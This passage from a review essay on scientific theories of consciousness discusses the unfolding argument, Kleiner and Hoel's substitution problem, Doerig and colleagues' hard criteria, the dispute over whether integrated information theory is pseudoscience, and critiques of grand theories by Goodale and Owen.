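2. For any network with feedback, some feedforward network turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it looks inside them.
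4. Researchers cannot treat what they find inside as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to discover how the inside produces consciousness.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that any theory identifying consciousness with a causal structure, such as feedback, is either false or outside science. In their example, two robots behave identically in every experiment, but only one has feedback. Both say that they see a red apple. If their reports count as evidence, the robot without feedback refutes the theory. If a proponent insists that this robot experiences nothing, the only support for that claim is the theory itself. Stimulating the robots' circuits would not settle the matter, because Doerig and colleagues count the current as another input. They also point out that engineers already build such pairs for simpler tasks. Feedforward networks learned to play Atari video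 games better than people, and recurrent networks then matched their scores.

The argument is strongest against integrated information theory, because its proponents openly deny that any feedforward system is conscious. Lamme's recurrent processing theory is the other main target. In a table published by Mudrik and colleagues, however, it appears as a form of functionalism, on which the functions to be explained "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". On that reading, a feedforward network that grouped features into objects in the right way would be conscious too. The argument would then not apply to Lamme's theory, but feedback would be only the way brains happen to carry out those functions. Workspace, higher-order and predictive theorists mostly say the same about their own mechanisms, which many patterns of wiring could carry out.

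Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, divide the replies into those that reject the argument's behaviourism and those that object to its hidden premise that brain states can't be used as evidence. According to the second objection, researchers can find out which brain activity accompanies confident reports in people and then use it as evidence in other cases. Without the ban on such evidence, the two robots are no longer indistinguishable and the argument fails. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) says that defenders of integrated information theory raise this second objection. They think it fair to treat a human differently from a black box that behaves the same way, because much is known about the human's internal structure. They also accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming from the start that consciousness is just another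 function.

A fuel gauge illustrates the limits of this reply. Someone could build one that always shows the right level without being connected to the tank. That would not refute the theory that ordinary gauges respond to petrol, because a mechanic can open the tank and check. Nobody can inspect another system's experience that way. A person can at most examine her own experience, and integrated information theorists start from there.

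Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, attack this starting point. They argue that if experience can vary while everything measurable stays the same, it has no causal power, and nobody can trust reports about it. The theory's axioms rest on these reports, so they conclude that anyone who accepts the theory should reject its axioms. A proponent can answer that each person knows the axioms from her own experience before she reports anything. But this answer still relies on a judgement that, according to the theory, a system with no experience could make just as confidently. The proponent's best defence is again that, in a human brain, the integrated tissue produces the judgement.

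The robots pose less of a problem for an illusionist. If seeming to have experience is just being disposed to make certain judgements, both robots seem to themselves to have it, and there is no further fact that an experiment could fail to detect. An illusionist who thinks that seeming to have experience also requires a particular kind of self-model would have to check whether unfolding had preserved that self-model.

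### When reports stay the same and predictions change

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, showed that the problem does not depend on feedback. Suppose two systems give the same report, but a theory makes incompatible predictions about their experiences based on their physical workings. An experimenter who infers experience from reports will infer the same experience in both systems. That inference can match at most one of the predictions, so the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems.

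Kleiner and Hoel call the change from p to p′ a substitution. One substitution is enough to falsify a theory in at least one case, but the problem is complete only if there is a substitution for every report an experiment could produce. This tends to happen when a theory's predictions are independent of the reports. A theorist could avoid it by making the predictions depend entirely on the reports. The simplest theory of that kind is that a system experiences whatever it says it experiences, and no report could count against it.

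*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the dilemma to functionalist and computational theories, although theorists had hoped that it threatened only causal structure theories. The argument replaces a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. A workspace theorist might say that the original program is conscious because it broadcasts information, but the shortest program may have no workspace. If the theorist's prediction changes for the shortest program, the theory faces the substitution problem. If it doesn't, the details of the original program never mattered, and the theory is trivial.

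Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies with a proof that substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. The proof protects those theories from being falsified before any experiment is run, but it doesn't by itself show that they avoid triviality, because a theory whose predictions follow from the reports also has no substitutions.

These arguments cover every physically possible system, but researchers mostly test theories on people. If patients without primary visual cortex reported vivid colours, that would count against a theory that tied visual experience to feedback into that area, regardless of what an unfolded robot reported. So theories can fail in the cases scientists care about most. But the dilemma does undermine the hope that a theory's success with human brains will show which very different systems have experiences.

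### Small networks and other systems

In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (2020), Doerig, Schurger and Herzog made the unfolding argument part of a checklist. They suggest in the abstract that there may be so many very different theories because researchers lack strict rules about how data should constrain them.

The checklist includes the small network argument. If a theorist claims that some feature is sufficient for consciousness, and a handful of neurons can have that feature, then those neurons should be conscious. Hardly anyone believes they are, so the theorist must have left something out. For example, two neurons that excite each other have feedback, Cleeremans illustrates redescription with only three neurons, and Graziano's ball-catching agent has an attention schema. Integrated information theorists accept that such small networks are conscious, and allow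 that even a pair of units has a minimal experience.

The blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) objects that most theories are about what makes brain-like systems conscious, so it is unfair to judge the proposed feature without the rest of the brain. This is a fair complaint, but theorists who make it should say which other parts matter. Naccache (2020), who helped to develop workspace theory, thinks the theory does very well on the checklist and can answer the small network argument. One natural answer is that a workspace needs many specialised processors to connect, which would exclude a network of three neurons but leave open how many processors are enough.

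Illusionists can reply, on more principled grounds, that three neurons cannot judge that they have an experience, so they don't even seem to themselves to have one. But Chalmers describes a simple program by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris, built around a theorem prover, whose output is structured like human reports of experience. Most people would deny that the program is conscious, so illusionists have to explain which judgements count and what a system must be able to do with them.

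The checklist also includes a large network argument. If every small network with the right feature is conscious, a brain contains countless small subjects, and the theorist must explain how they combine into one. Integrated information theory addresses this by counting only the system with the highest φ among overlapping systems as conscious.

Finally, Doerig and colleagues require a theory to cover systems other than awake humans, or else to give a strong argument that only humans can be conscious. Whyte and colleagues don't meet this requirement because they deliberately take no position on systems very unlike human brains. Doerig and colleagues also fault attention schema theory on this point. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* argues that this misreads Graziano, who does discuss other systems and expects most mammals and birds to have an attention schema. Theorists can meet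 the requirement by giving an answer, but nobody yet has an independent way to tell whether the answer is right.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, propose seven questions that every theory should address. They keep the demand about other systems but leave out challenges that arise from particular theoretical commitments. One question, which bears directly on subjectivity, is why the subject who has the experience is also the one who initiates the action. They think many theories have neglected it. Deane's model of control offers an answer, but a theory of feedback in visual cortex barely addresses the question.

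### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, a few months after the Cogitate team first presented results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to press coverage of it as a leading and well-tested theory. In their view, the experiment had tested claims about the back of the brain that many other theorists share, but not the theory's core claims. They also worried about how people might use the theory in debates over coma patients, fetuses and lab-grown brain tissue.

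Critics set out the case again in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal. They described the dispute as a clash of two paradigms, in which their opponents try to explain what the brain does, while they start from experience and look for its physical counterpart. In their view, a theory that explained only functions would not explain consciousness.

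Reviewers have since been cautious. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige report the controversy without taking a side. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, labels the theory "empirically grounded; some claims contested as unfalsifiable". That label is more accurate than "pseudoscience", because experiments could refute both the prediction about distances across the blind spot and the claim that grid-like areas at the back of the cortex are the basis of visual experience. The claim that experience *is* a causal structure is harder to test, because two systems could differ in that structure and give the same reports. Critics are right that confirming the anatomical predictions would do little to support that claim.

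Theorists do not find it easy to say what would change their minds. When Mudrik and colleagues asked for potential challenges to each theory, the one given for workspace theory was a specific result, someone experiencing two incompatible contents at the same moment. Proponents of integrated information theory listed evidence that would count against their claims about the brain. The challenges given for recurrent processing theory and higher-order theories were closer to methodological problems. For recurrent processing theory, Lamme named the need to stop treating reports as the gold standard. For higher-order theories, the problem was how to translate a philosophical distinction between representations into neural terms.

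### What researchers choose to measure

According to Mudrik and colleagues, a 2022 study by Yaron and colleagues could predict which theory an experiment would support from the methods the researchers had chosen, regardless of the result. Some of this is probably bias. If a laboratory always asks participants to report what they see, it is likely to find the prefrontal activity that its theory requires. But the theories are also about different things. Someone who studies sleep and anaesthesia will use different methods from someone who studies masked pictures, and will usually have a different theory in mind. The choice of method cannot fully explain a theory's success, but nobody can tell how much it explains until rival theorists accept the same experiment.

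A single experiment may test several theories at once, according to Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige. For example, Lamme's theory and integrated information theory make the same prediction about the back of the brain, so a result there cannot favour one over the other. To see how common such overlap is, they examined 12 accounts of consciousness and ten kinds of measurement, and recorded which measurements each account's proponents had made predictions about. Of the ten accounts that concern how particular contents become conscious, six make explicit predictions about activity in the cortex, and three more do so on a reasonable interpretation. Only one of the ten makes an explicit prediction about how many possible actions are competing at the time.

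The experiments were also narrow. Of the 45 in the main sample, 32 used emotionally neutral pictures, one was about sensing the body, and none used pleasant or unpleasant content. Under looser inclusion rules, 6 of 57 experiments used such content. This is a problem for theories of subjectivity, because Seth, Damasio and Solms all base the sense of being someone on feeling and the body.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige warn that measuring something new will not distinguish between the theories unless they predict different results. They found one promising difference, over whether consciousness plays any part in conflicts that involve only automatic bodily functions. One family of theories implies that it doesn't. Predictive and higher-order theorists may think it does, but that is an interpretation of what they have written. No one can run the decisive experiment yet because researchers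 have no validated way to tell, without asking, whether a person is aware of a signal from inside her body.

The authors acknowledge weaknesses in the audit. They chose the theories and experiments by hand. Three of the ten measurements overlap with their own framework, and when they used an independent list of 12 features, every feature was addressed by at least one theory. The gaps therefore depend partly on what they chose to measure. The concentration on the cortex and on neutral pictures is harder to dismiss.

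### Careful experiments without grand theories

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen published a paper in *Neuron* in 2026 titled "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?" Their answer is no, according to Highfield (2026) in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* They argue that the theories' core claims are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively", so theorists can explain away a negative finding as a problem of implementation.

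Their main example comes from Owen's own work. About twenty years ago, his team scanned a patient in a vegetative state who most doctors would have assumed was unaware. They asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and her brain responded as healthy people's brains do. Some later patients used the same tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. The researchers had simply asked whether a scanner could detect awareness that bedside tests missed, and no grand theory had predicted what they found.

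The tennis task is a good example, but it does not show that researchers can do without theory. To conclude that the patient was conscious, they had to assume that nobody can follow such an instruction unconsciously. A workspace theorist can at least explain why that might be true, because on that theory the workspace is what lets people hold an instruction in mind and act on it. The task also cannot identify a patient who feels pain but can't follow instructions. Finding such a patient requires some idea of what pain depends on.

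Highfield reports that Seth defends adversarial tests because he thinks they force the theories into sharper focus. Some of the evidence supports him. Workspace theorists openly changed their prediction about what happens when a picture disappears, in a published protocol. Goodale and Owen would call this flexibility, but it is a serious fault only if the revised prediction would fit any result.

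Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, questions the assumption that one general theory should eventually prevail. This doubt has some force for subjectivity in particular, because the position from which someone sees an apple, her sense that the seeing is hers, and her conviction that the experience cannot be explained could have quite different causes.

In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts blame the impasse on a belief both sides take for granted, that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. If experience comes and goes, a participant who says she saw a picture for a whole second may be reporting how long the picture lasted rather than how long she experienced it. Brain activity that continues for the full second would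 then be poor evidence of experience, and a brief burst might be better evidence. Dehaene's finding that pictures occupy central processing only briefly fits this suggestion, though a realist could object that the continuity is part of what the experience is like.
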